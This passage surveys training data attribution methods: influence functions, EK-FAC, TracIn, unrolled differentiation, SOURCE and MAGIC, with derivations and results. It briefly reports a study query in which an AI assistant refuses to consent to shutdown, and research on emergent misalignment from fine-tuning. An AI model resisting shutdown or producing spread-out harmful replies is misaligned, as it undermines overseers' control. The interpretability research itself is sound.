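A large server could hold the smaller Hessian, and a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second could invert it in a few minutes. The same processor would need about 300,000 years to invert the larger one.

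Even for the MNIST network, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) used random batches to estimate a compressed version of the inverse Hessian rather than forming the Hessian itself. Unlike their CIFAR-10 experiment, this one covered all the layers, including the lower ones. But the estimator sometimes failed to converge, and the scores were noisy. Lower learning rates and larger batches reduced these problems but made the method slow.

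### Multiplying by a matrix without writing it down

To score training examples for a query q, we need the vector

x = (G + δI)⁻¹∇l_q

where G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian and δ is the damping. The score of each training example is then the dot product x·∇l_z, up to the factor 1/n. This means solving one system of equations per query, not one per training example.

We can solve that system without storing G, because the solvers only need to multiply G by vectors. For the ordinary Hessian, such a Hessian-vector product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in a direction v:

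Hv = d/dt ∇L(θ + tv), at t = 0

In the two-parameter network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the gradient at a = b = 1 is (0, 0). If v = (1, 0), moving the parameters by tv raises a by t and changes the gradient to (t, t + t²). Its rate of change at t = 0 is (1, 1), the first column of the Hessian. In a large network, automatic differentiation finds this rate with about as much computation as a few gradients, storing only vectors of length p. Products with G take a similar amount of work.

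Conjugate gradients is the standard way to solve such a system when the matrix is positive definite. The solution x is the minimum of the quadratic

½xᵀ(G + δI)x − x·∇l_q

so the method starts at x = 0 and moves downhill. Each step goes exactly as far as the lowest point along its direction, and the method chooses each new direction so that it does not undo the progress made along earlier ones. In exact arithmetic, it needs only as many steps as the matrix has distinct eigenvalues. But every step requires a product over the whole training set, because noise from random batches spoils the relation between directions.

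Koh and Liang therefore found LiSSA more practical. It starts from r₀ = ∇l_q and repeats

rⱼ = ∇l_q + [I − α(G + δI)]rⱼ₋₁

with a new random batch for G at each step. If α is small enough, αrⱼ approaches x. The method is a matrix version of the series 1/(1 − m) = 1 + m + m² + …, cut off after j steps.

LiSSA's series converges slowly in flat directions. Suppose α = 0.5 and the damped curvature is 2 in one direction and 0.002 in another. The inverse should be 0.5 in the first direction, and LiSSA starts at this value. In the second it should be 500, but after 1,000 steps LiSSA has reached only 316. Zhu and Cangelosi note that LiSSA typically needs hundreds to thousands of Hessian-vector products, and that the random batches add error. Each new query also requires a new run.

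### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces G with a matrix that is easy to invert. Researchers developed it in 2015 to speed up training. Take a layer that multiplies M inputs, a, by a weight matrix to produce P outputs, s. If g is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to s, the gradient with respect to the weights is gaᵀ. K-FAC uses this structure as follows:

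1. Run training examples through the network. For each one, draw a label at random from the model's own predicted probabilities, and compute g for that label in every layer. With the usual classification loss, averaging the products of the resulting weight gradients gives G. Using the true labels would give a different matrix.
2. Set to zero every entry of G that pairs parameters from different layers. This leaves one block per layer.
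3. For each layer, average aaᵀ to get an M × M matrix A, and average ggᵀ to get a P × P matrix S.
4. Approximate the layer's block by the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which contains every product of an entry of A and an entry of S.
5. Invert A and S separately. If V is the layer's part of a gradient, written as a P × M matrix, its product with the inverse is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of G has 10¹² entries. A and S together have only two million.

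Step 4 assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, and K-FAC's estimate can be wrong when they aren't. For example, a weight's input a might be 1 for half the examples and 0 for the rest. If the gradient g always equals a, the average of a²g² is ½, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of g² and gets ¼. If g always equals 1 − a, the true average is 0, and K-FAC still gives ¼.

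EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, fixes this example. It keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient measured along its eigenvector. In a real layer the eigenvectors may still point in the wrong directions, and EK-FAC doesn't correct them. Damping just adds δ to each eigenvalue. For a billion parameters in square weight matrices, EK-FAC stores about 12 gigabytes, while the full matrix would take 4 million terabytes. Once EK-FAC has been fitted to the model, each query needs only a few matrix multiplications.

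### What K-FAC drops between layers

In step 2, K-FAC sets to zero the entries that describe how layers act together. In the two-parameter network at a = b = 1, all four entries of G are 1. If we give weight ε to a new example with input 1 and target 2, the output should rise at a rate of 1 and each parameter at a rate of ½. With the two entries between layers set to zero, the formula computes each parameter's change as if the other parameter were fixed, so each rises at a rate of 1 and the output rises twice as fast as it should.

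In a chain of L such layers, the same calculation overestimates the effect by a factor of L. A constant factor would not change the ranking of training examples, but in a real network the overlap between layers can differ between examples.

Hong and colleagues measured how much this step and the others reduce the correlation with retraining in their small digit classifiers. For the eight-layer network, the table shows how much of the total drop from the exact Hessian to K-FAC comes from each step. The first row repeats the earlier figures for replacing H by G.

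| Approximation | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing H by G | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Dropping curvature between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Using the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Using K-FAC's uncorrected eigenvalues | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The negative figure means the scores improved slightly at that step. After long training, dropping the curvature between layers reduced accuracy the most. K-FAC's eigenvalues account for less than half of the lost correlation in every setting in the paper's tables, although the abstract attributes most of the loss to them. They are more often the largest source of error in the inverse matrix itself, which is a different measure.

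These percentages also don't show the size of the total drop. The five methods gave more similar results after 1,000 epochs, so the 47 percent is a share of a smaller drop. The effect of depth is unclear. At 100 epochs, the share due to ignoring curvature between layers rose from 9 percent in the shallowest network to 26 percent in the deepest, but it was between 25 and 47 percent in shallow networks with wider layers.

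### Influence in a model with 52 billion parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to large language models. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, fitted EK-FAC to four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million parameters.

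They included only the weights of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a language model's parameters. They held the attention layers and embeddings fixed, and acknowledged that this probably misses some influence. For the largest models, they also split each layer's matrices into smaller blocks to save memory.

Once the researchers had handled the inverse, computing the training gradients became the bottleneck. Doing this for the whole training corpus would take as much computation as training the model, and a simple search would repeat it for every query. The researchers instead compressed the vector x for each query so that hundreds of these vectors fitted in memory, then compared each training gradient with all of them at once. For most experiments they searched at least 10 million passages, which was only a fraction of the corpus,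 so they may have missed more influential passages.

One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with its crew to stay. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. Individual scores were small. Adding a copy of a passage rarely changed the log-probability of a reply by more than 0.1, so the replies seem to depend on many passages.

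The researchers checked the scores against the PBRF, the response of a model held close to its trained predictions and weights, instead of retraining. On small networks, they computed the PBRF accurately for 500 training examples at a time. Both EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated better with the PBRF than the plain dot product of gradients did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster when there were several queries. The results were similar for five queries on the 810-million-parameter model, although the researchers could only approximate the PBRF for that model.

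This supports using EK-FAC for the calculation, but it does not show what would happen if someone trained the model without the passages. The researchers ran no such check on the three larger models.

### How influence spreads over the layers

Dropping the curvature between layers has the advantage of making the score a sum of separate terms, one for each layer. The researchers calculated these terms for 50 queries in the 52-billion-parameter model, using the 500 highest-scoring passages for each query. On average, the lower, middle and upper layers contributed almost equally.

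Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for queries involving famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for those involving mathematics, programming and translation. When the researchers used only the middle third of the layers to score passages for a query about inflation, the highest-scoring passage discussed several economic indicators but didn't mention the consumer price index, which was the answer. When they used only the upper or lower third, the highest-scoring passages repeated the answer's wording.

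These results are good evidence that last-layer scores for a language model would differ from scores that cover every layer. They are weaker evidence about which layers learned from a passage. In the two-parameter network, the block approximation credits both layers equally, but it credits each with the whole correction. The PBRF comparison checks the total score, not how it is divided among the layers.

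### Compressed gradients and TrackStar

EK-FAC still needs the full gradient of every training example. At four bytes per number, the gradients of 5 million sentences in a billion-parameter model would take up 20 million gigabytes. Gradient projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. On average this preserves dot products, so similar gradients stay similar. If each short vector has 10,000 numbers, the vectors for the same sentences take up only 200 gigabytes, and a developer can reuse them for every new query. Every layer can contribute, because each weight matrix has its own projection.

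Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods that use compressed gradients:

- GradSim takes the similarity of the compressed gradients and ignores curvature.
- TrackStar, a method from 2025, estimates curvature by averaging the products of compressed gradients. It mixes an average over the training data with one over the queries, so that features common to all the queries do not dominate the scores. It uses the true labels, so the result only loosely resembles the Hessian.
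- Their version of K-FAC estimates A and S from the full network, then combines the inverse with the projection.

All three versions scale the gradients to the same length, so that a few examples with very large gradients do not dominate.

This K-FAC version leaves out the word embeddings and the final layer that turns features into word scores. Representer points cover only the final layer, so the two methods cover entirely different parameters.

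### A test with known training data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the three methods on their GPT-2-type models, which they trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a chosen property. For the main test, they kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences probably mattered for those queries.

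Each query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers scored up to 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, then counted how many of the top ten showed the property. Their baseline was BM25, a standard search method that matches words and needs no model. The table gives the highest rates for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens and a second model trained on Wikipedia.

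| Property | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation ("not playing anymore") | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, main model | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia model | 26% | Lower |

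K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. So even a rough approximation of the curvature helps to find relevant sentences.

BM25 probably scores perfectly on reflexives because of how the test is designed. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, so matching the word "himself" is enough. The same design hurts BM25 on facts. If the pair is "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", subtracting the scores leaves BM25 matching only the word "France". It improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version only.

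A sentence can be relevant without having the property. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy", and most of the other sentences K-FAC selected for the grammatical properties were partially linked in this way. The results for facts are harder to justify. Of the top ten sentences from K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, only 19 percent mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66 percent mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling the gradients gives more weight to a name in a very short text.

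The study also shows how much the scores depend on computational shortcuts. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues raised the average share of relevant sentences only from 55.9 to 56.1 percent. But when Sindlinger and colleagues scored full training gradients against compressed queries, as in the 2023 study, the rankings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from projected gradients. Both methods found a similar share of relevant sentences on the 16 query pairs tested. A method can therefore be good at finding relevant sentences even if its exact ranking is unreliable.

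### Asking about a concept

Word matching arises partly because the query is defined by the loss on a particular reply. That loss depends on the reply's wording, so training texts with the same words tend to score highly. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. They chose a direction v in the features of one hidden layer, for example one associated with "evil" replies. The influence formula then uses the gradient of v·h(q) instead of the loss gradient, where h(q) is the query's feature vector at that layer. They used EK-FAC for the inverse.

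The features at a hidden layer do not depend on the layers above it. The gradient of v·h(q) is zero for every parameter in those layers, so with EK-FAC those parameters contribute nothing to the score. Concept-based queries can therefore measure influence only through the chosen layer and those below it.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which harmful answers spread to new subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on four datasets, each made up of half benign examples and half flawed ones, such as bad medical advice. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another language model rate how evil its replies were. The concept-based scores did best on all four datasets, although the researchers say these scores performed comparably to ordinary influence functions overall.

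Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with concepts and 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions. A simpler filter, which ranks training examples by how strongly the concept appears in their features, took 57 seconds. It uses no gradients or Hessian, yet in many settings it worked about as well as influence functions. Because this filter does not trace influence through the parameters at all, successful filtering is weak evidence that a method traces it correctly.

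### Lower layers without a stationary point

Pruthi and colleagues questioned whether representer points could account for the lower layers, and the method still has no decomposition of the final score that includes those layers. LiSSA and EK-FAC do not need a stationary point, because they use the parameters from the end of training and damped Gauss–Newton curvature. A developer can now compute influence through most layers of a very large model, so the doubt about lower layers no longer holds as an objection to the influence formula.

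However, this result does not fully resolve the doubt. The scores approximate the PBRF and, like it, may miss an example's role in creating a lower-layer feature early in training.

Tests of the scores' predictions have also given mixed results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used EK-FAC scores to find training examples predicted to make four language models more or less likely to decline unanswerable questions. The researchers deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, then retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order. The formula is meant to predict the effects of exactly these changes, but the effects were inconsistent and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples worked much better than rewriting answers chosen at random, so the scores contained some useful information.

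The data may partly explain the difference from Kowal and colleagues' filtering results. Half of the examples in their datasets were flawed in the same way, whereas *From Reweighting to Rewriting* usually changed only 2.5 percent of a general fine-tuning dataset. Neither study measured the lower layers separately. That would require scoring examples through those layers alone, then retraining those layers without the examples while holding the upper layers fixed.

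## Following the training path instead of the end point

The influence formula and the representer decomposition both use a single set of parameters and require the gradient to be zero there. Other methods follow the parameters through training and calculate how each step contributed to the result. Every training run consists of steps, whether or not it converges, so these methods also apply to networks that haven't finished training.

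### Crediting each training step

Gradient tracing, or TracIn, starts from the case where training uses one example per step. It credits the fall in the query's loss during each step, l_q(θₜ) − l_q(θₜ₊₁), to the example used in that step. The score of a training example z is the sum of these falls over all the steps that used z. Pruthi and colleagues note that the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

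Measuring these falls directly would require knowing the query during training. A first-order approximation avoids this. A gradient step on z with learning rate ηₜ moves the parameters by −ηₜ∇l_z(θₜ), so if the step is short, the loss on q falls by about

ηₜ · ∇l_q(θₜ) · ∇l_z(θₜ)

This is positive if z and q push the parameters in similar directions. With a batch of b examples, each example's product is divided by b.

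We can check the approximation on the model with one parameter θ and the targets 1, 2 and 6. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and uses the targets in the order 6, 1, 2. The query has target 4, so its loss starts at 8.

| Target used | Its gradient | θ after the step | Actual fall in query loss | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −6 | 0.6 | 2.22 | 2.40 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.64 | 0.135 | 0.136 |
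| 2 | −1.36 | 0.776 | 0.448 | 0.457 |

The actual falls add up to 2.80, the total fall in the loss. The credit depends on the order of the examples. If the 1 had come first, it would have received 0.395, nearly three times as much.

Keeping the parameters from every step is impractical for a large network, so Pruthi and colleagues use a handful of saved checkpoints θᵢ:

Σᵢ ηᵢ · ∇l_q(θᵢ) · ∇l_z(θᵢ)

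This formula assumes that each example is used once in training between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It replaces the parameters at the time an example is used with those at the next checkpoint, so the order of the examples no longer matters. Pruthi and colleagues see this as an improvement in one sense, because another run would use a different order. The formula doesn't require a stationary point, an inverse Hessian or refitting the model.

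The first-order and checkpoint approximations did little harm on MNIST. The first-order estimate of the change in a test image's loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change, and using every step found mislabelled images only slightly faster than using checkpoints.

### The test on mislabelled images

For their main comparison, Pruthi and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 after changing 10 percent of the training labels. They gave each changed image the wrong label that a correctly trained network had scored highest. They then ranked the training images by self-influence, the influence of an image on its own loss. Mislabeled images tend to have high self-influence because the network can learn each wrong label only from the image itself.

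Gradient tracing found more than 80 percent of the mislabelled images in the first 20 percent of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points found less than 50 percent in the same share of theirs. All three methods used only the last layer, so the test does not measure how well they trace influence through the lower layers.

It also does not show that the missing stationary point caused the gap. By the end of training, the network matched 99.6 percent of the labels it had been given, so it had learned at least 96 percent of the wrong ones, and the gradients of those images were probably small. Gradient tracing also used checkpoints from much earlier, before the network had learned many of the wrong labels. At each checkpoint, an image's self-influence in the last layer is the squared size of its prediction error times the squared length of its feature vector. Much of gradient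 tracing's advantage may therefore come from measuring errors early.

The checkpoints contained different information. The checkpoint from epoch 30 revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from epoch 150 revealed more mislabelled trucks. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the network learns different classes at different times.

### The missing effect on later steps

Gradient tracing divides the change in loss over one training run among the training examples. It is less accurate for predicting a run without z, because removing z from one step changes the parameters at which every later step computes its gradient. Schioppa and colleagues object that gradient tracing omits this effect.

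To see what is missing, let sₜ be the rate at which the parameters after t steps change with the extra weight ε on z. Differentiating a step of gradient descent on L(θ) + ε·l_z(θ) gives

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − η∇l_z(θₜ) − ηHₜsₜ

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t. The middle term is the direct push from z, and gradient tracing adds up these pushes. The last term is the response of the training objective to the shift that has already built up. Where the curvature is positive, it pulls the parameters back. Gradient tracing leaves it out.

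Suppose training starts at the minimum of an objective with curvature 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. The parameters stay there when ε = 0, so z has the same gradient g at every step. After T steps, the recursion gives a shift of −(1 − 0.9ᵀ)g, whereas gradient tracing gives −0.1Tg.

| Steps | True first-order shift | Gradient tracing | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10g | −0.10g | −g |
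| 10 | −0.65g | −g | −g |
| 50 | −0.995g | −5g | −g |

The gradient-tracing estimate is exact for one step but then grows without limit. The true shift settles at −g, the value the influence formula gives. The two methods agree at 10 steps only because 10 × 0.1 = 1. Influence functions are therefore accurate after long training near a minimum, and gradient tracing over a few steps.

Gradient tracing gives too much weight to steep directions relative to flat ones, because steep directions settle faster in a real network. If every direction had the same curvature, all the scores would be too large by the same factor, and the error would not affect rankings.

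### Runs that drift apart

If the curvature is −1 instead of 1, the last term in the recursion pushes the parameters further away at each step, so a tiny change in the data can lead to a very different model. The shift after 50 steps is −116g, compared with −5g from gradient tracing and +g from the influence formula.

Schioppa and colleagues prove a bound on how far two such runs can separate. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. If the gradients change by at most Cε when z gains weight ε, and A limits how fast the losses and gradients change with the parameters, the distance between the final parameters is at most

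CεS(1 + exp(2AS))

In this worst case, the distance can grow exponentially with S. A first-order estimate is reliable only while the distance stays small.

To see what happens in practice, they fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences and trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. From a saved checkpoint, they continued training twice with the same batches and random numbers, but gave 16 training examples extra weight in one run. The distance between the runs did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

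They then checked whether influence scores could predict the effect of slightly reducing one example's weight. They computed the scores at the starting checkpoint for 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and compared them with the actual changes in loss as training continued. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily.

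This is their evidence that influence scores hold for only a limited number of further steps. But the scores came from a single checkpoint and could not account for the steps that followed. The experiment shows that such scores go out of date, but not that a method that follows the later steps would also fail.

Such scores can still help correct mistakes. Schioppa and colleagues took the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, changed their labels to the correct answer for the query, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples, but with the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2 percent.

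### Unrolled differentiation

Unrolled differentiation keeps the term that gradient tracing leaves out. For plain gradient descent, it follows the recursion for sₜ to the end of training.

The fit that stopped at θ = 2 shows the difference. Suppose there are 300 targets, in equal numbers of 1s, 2s and 6s, and that training went from θ = 0 to θ = 2 in many tiny steps. We can repeat exactly the same steps but give one 6 zero weight:

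| Method | Change in the final θ |
|---|---|
| Gradient tracing | −0.0177 |
| Influence formula | −0.0133 |
| Unrolled differentiation | −0.0103 |
| Repeating the run | −0.0103 |

Gradient tracing ignores the effect of the other targets, and the influence formula assumes that the shift has finished changing. Unrolled differentiation gives the right answer because it accounts for both the other targets and the length of training, but it does not predict the result of retraining to convergence.

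The calculation can run in either direction. Going forwards, a program updates sₜ alongside the parameters. It needs no stored history, but it must keep a separate vector for every training example of interest. Going backwards from the query's gradient gives the scores of all the training examples at once, but it requires the parameters from every step. Storing them would take 40 terabytes for a billion-parameter model trained for 10,000 steps. The largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling by 2024 had 300,000 parameters, according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

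### SOURCE, a compromise between the path and the end point

Bae, Lin and colleagues propose SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. The recursion then has a simple solution. For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, the formula multiplies the example's gradient in a direction of curvature μ by

(1 − exp(−ηKμ))/μ

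In steep directions this factor is close to 1/μ, as in the influence formula. In flat directions it is close to ηK, as in gradient tracing. If ηK = 10, the factor is 0.5 for a direction with curvature 2 and 9.95 for one with curvature 0.001, where the inverse Hessian would give 1,000. The parameters do not have time to move that far in a flat direction, so SOURCE removes the instability without a separate damping term.

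The factor behaves much like 1/(μ + δ) with δ = 1/(ηK), so Bae and colleagues argue that damped influence functions are approximately SOURCE with a single segment. On this interpretation, a shorter training run or a lower learning rate calls for stronger damping.

With a curvature of −0.5, the factor would be 295, which has the right sign but grows exponentially with ηK. SOURCE avoids negative curvature by using EK-FAC, so it cannot reproduce the exponential separation that Schioppa and colleagues measured.

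In the experiments, SOURCE used six checkpoints and three segments. It takes about as much computation as running EK-FAC influence functions once for every checkpoint. Bae and colleagues retrained models on random subsets of the data and measured the rank correlation between the results and each method's predictions. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE did better than gradient tracing, influence functions and TRAK on the regression, image and language tasks. With scores averaged over ten runs, it was still the best except on CIFAR-10.

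Two further experiments tested the situations in which a stationary point is missing:

- The researchers trained networks for only three epochs on data with deliberate errors. Influence functions did worse than gradient tracing here, although they had done better on networks trained nearly to convergence. SOURCE did best.
- They trained networks on one dataset and then on another, and attributed the final predictions to the first dataset. The final parameters need not be a stationary point for the first dataset, and the influence formula cannot separate the two stages. SOURCE can, by giving each stage its own segment.

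This is better evidence about early stopping than the mislabelling test, because it compares the methods with the results of retraining and varies the amount of training. All the methods' correlations fell sharply when the researchers removed only one example.

### MAGIC, an exact calculation

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, made exact unrolling practical for much larger models. They fix every source of randomness, so that the same weights on the training examples always produce the same model. For plain gradient descent, and leaving aside the division by batch size, the method works as follows:

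1. Start at the end of training with the query's gradient, Δ = ∇l_q(θ_T).
2. Go back one step, and recover the parameters θₜ and the batch used there.
3. For each example z in the batch, add −ηₜΔ · ∇l_z(θₜ) to its score.
4. Replace Δ by (I − ηₜHₜ)Δ, and return to step 2 until the start of training.

The score is the rate at which the final loss on q changes with the weight of z. Gradient tracing uses the query's gradient at each step, whereas Δ measures how a change at that step would affect the loss on q at the end of training. To save memory, the program stores only a few states and recomputes the others as needed. For T training steps, the number of stored states grows with log T, and the calculation takes about T + T log T steps.

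Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing a random 1 percent of the training data and repeating the run. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to follow instructions. The correlation there was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly. Its accuracy declined as they removed more data, up to 20 percent, as expected of a first-order estimate.

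Part of the gap arises because the methods predict different things. EK-FAC and TRAK do not use a run's data order or starting parameters, so they cannot predict effects that depend on them. MAGIC predicts what would have happened in this particular run, which is close to the question about the antelopes. Predicting the average over new runs would require repeating the calculation for several of them.

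The method takes three to five times as much computation as training, and it needs a new calculation for each query. One query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on a single processor, so 1,000 queries would take more than ten days. EK-FAC and TRAK were slower for one query, but additional queries add little to their running time.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to handle many queries. Every backward step is linear in Δ, so starting with a weighted sum of several queries' gradients gives the same weighted sum of their scores. They choose a small number of these combinations and estimate each query's scores from the results, which takes one backward and one forward pass through training per combination. They propose two ways to choose the combinations, MAGE for recovering the scores themselves and SPELL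 for predicting retraining. On a ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters, each did better at its own task than the alternatives they tested.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, where small changes in the data weights lead to small changes in the scores. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the data used in those steps. The method also needs the training code, the data order and the saved states, which a developer can keep but a user who receives only the finished network cannot reconstruct.

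### Recovering influence functions without convexity

The quadratic example suggests that unrolled differentiation approaches the influence formula as training continues. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove this for stochastic gradient descent without assuming a convex objective. If a run converges to a local minimum, the unrolled shift approaches the influence formula with the pseudo-inverse of the Hessian, plus a component in the flat directions that may depend on the training path. If the run converges to a saddle, they expect the shift to diverge.

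The proof still requires training to approach a stationary point. The learning rate must decline, but slowly enough that the steps could cover any distance. The gradient of z must have no component in the flat directions at the minimum, the nonzero eigenvalues must stay away from zero, and training must approach the minimum fast enough. The theorem removes the need for a unique minimum, but it does not justify using the formula on a network whose training stopped early.

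It is also compatible with the exponential separation of runs. Near a minimum, positive curvature pulls two runs back together, but earlier in training they may pass through regions of negative curvature. The bound that Schioppa and colleagues prove must cover the worst case along the training path.

In a regression task that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90 percent late in training. It was higher with small learning rates. The flat directions contributed almost nothing to the predictions, so ignoring them made little difference. The experiment used one small dataset and compared the two estimates with each other, not with the results of retraining.

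Mlodozeniec and colleagues use these results for distributional attribution, their method of predicting changes in the distribution of trained models. They train several models and add a calculated shift to each model's parameters. The shifted models are approximate samples from the distribution of models trained without the example. On the concrete data, the shifted models' predictions were closer to those of retrained networks than the original models' predictions were. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find images whose removal made training results less variable.

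From this point of view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". A method may correctly predict the change in the distribution even if it cannot predict the difference between two individual runs. Panda, Tarsadiya and Souray (2025) note in *f-INE* that an example may appear critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. They replace the usual score with a statistical test that accounts for the randomness of training. They report that it reliably found planted examples that changed the opinions expressed by the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

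### How accuracy depends on the training recipe

Two studies from 2026 examined when methods that follow training give accurate results. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) first considers the optimiser. Most unrolling formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers usually train modern networks with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each parameter. Removing an example therefore also changes these averages, which affect later steps.

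The researchers derived a version of unrolled differentiation that includes the averages. They compared its scores with the effect of removing an example from one training step and then repeating the rest of the run. The table gives the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried in each setting.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
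|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate often mattered more. Even the correct formula was almost useless for the convolutional network at the highest rate. Accuracy also depended on how much training remained after an example was removed, and was nearly perfect for examples removed shortly before the end. Both patterns fit the bound from Schioppa and colleagues, which depends on the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps. But lowering the learning rate to improve attribution means training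 a different model.

Deng and colleagues also used the scores to select training data during a run. They estimated each candidate example's effect on the validation loss K steps later. A larger K accounts for more of the example's consequences but adds more error. On MNIST, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001.

*MathaMAGICal* tested MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, the backward gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Growth of 0.4 percent per step multiplies the gradient by about 10⁵³ over the run, which is more than a standard 32-bit number can hold, and 44.7 percent of the scores came out infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the gradient made all the scores finite, but their rank correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is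 close to chance.

The method worked well over short windows. The researchers started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters and attributed only the next 100 steps. Correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99 in all four windows, which covered training before, during and after the model learned the skill. A product of gradients at a single checkpoint had almost no predictive value on the same tests. For the smaller model, extending the window to 400 steps reduced the correlation to −0.08, but the batches were also smaller, so the longer window may not be the only cause.

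These failures do not contradict the high correlations that Ilyas and Engstrom found for complete runs. Ilyas and Engstrom started their language models from pretrained parameters and had already warned that the early steps of training may not be smooth. An exact derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small change, so if slightly different runs separate quickly, it can fail to predict the effect of removing even 1 percent of the data.

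The rankings also varied from run to run. When the researchers scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rank correlations were at most 0.09. Patterns across categories of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. In a separate test, the researchers removed one category at a time over eight epochs. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when random data was removed instead. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to present its answers.
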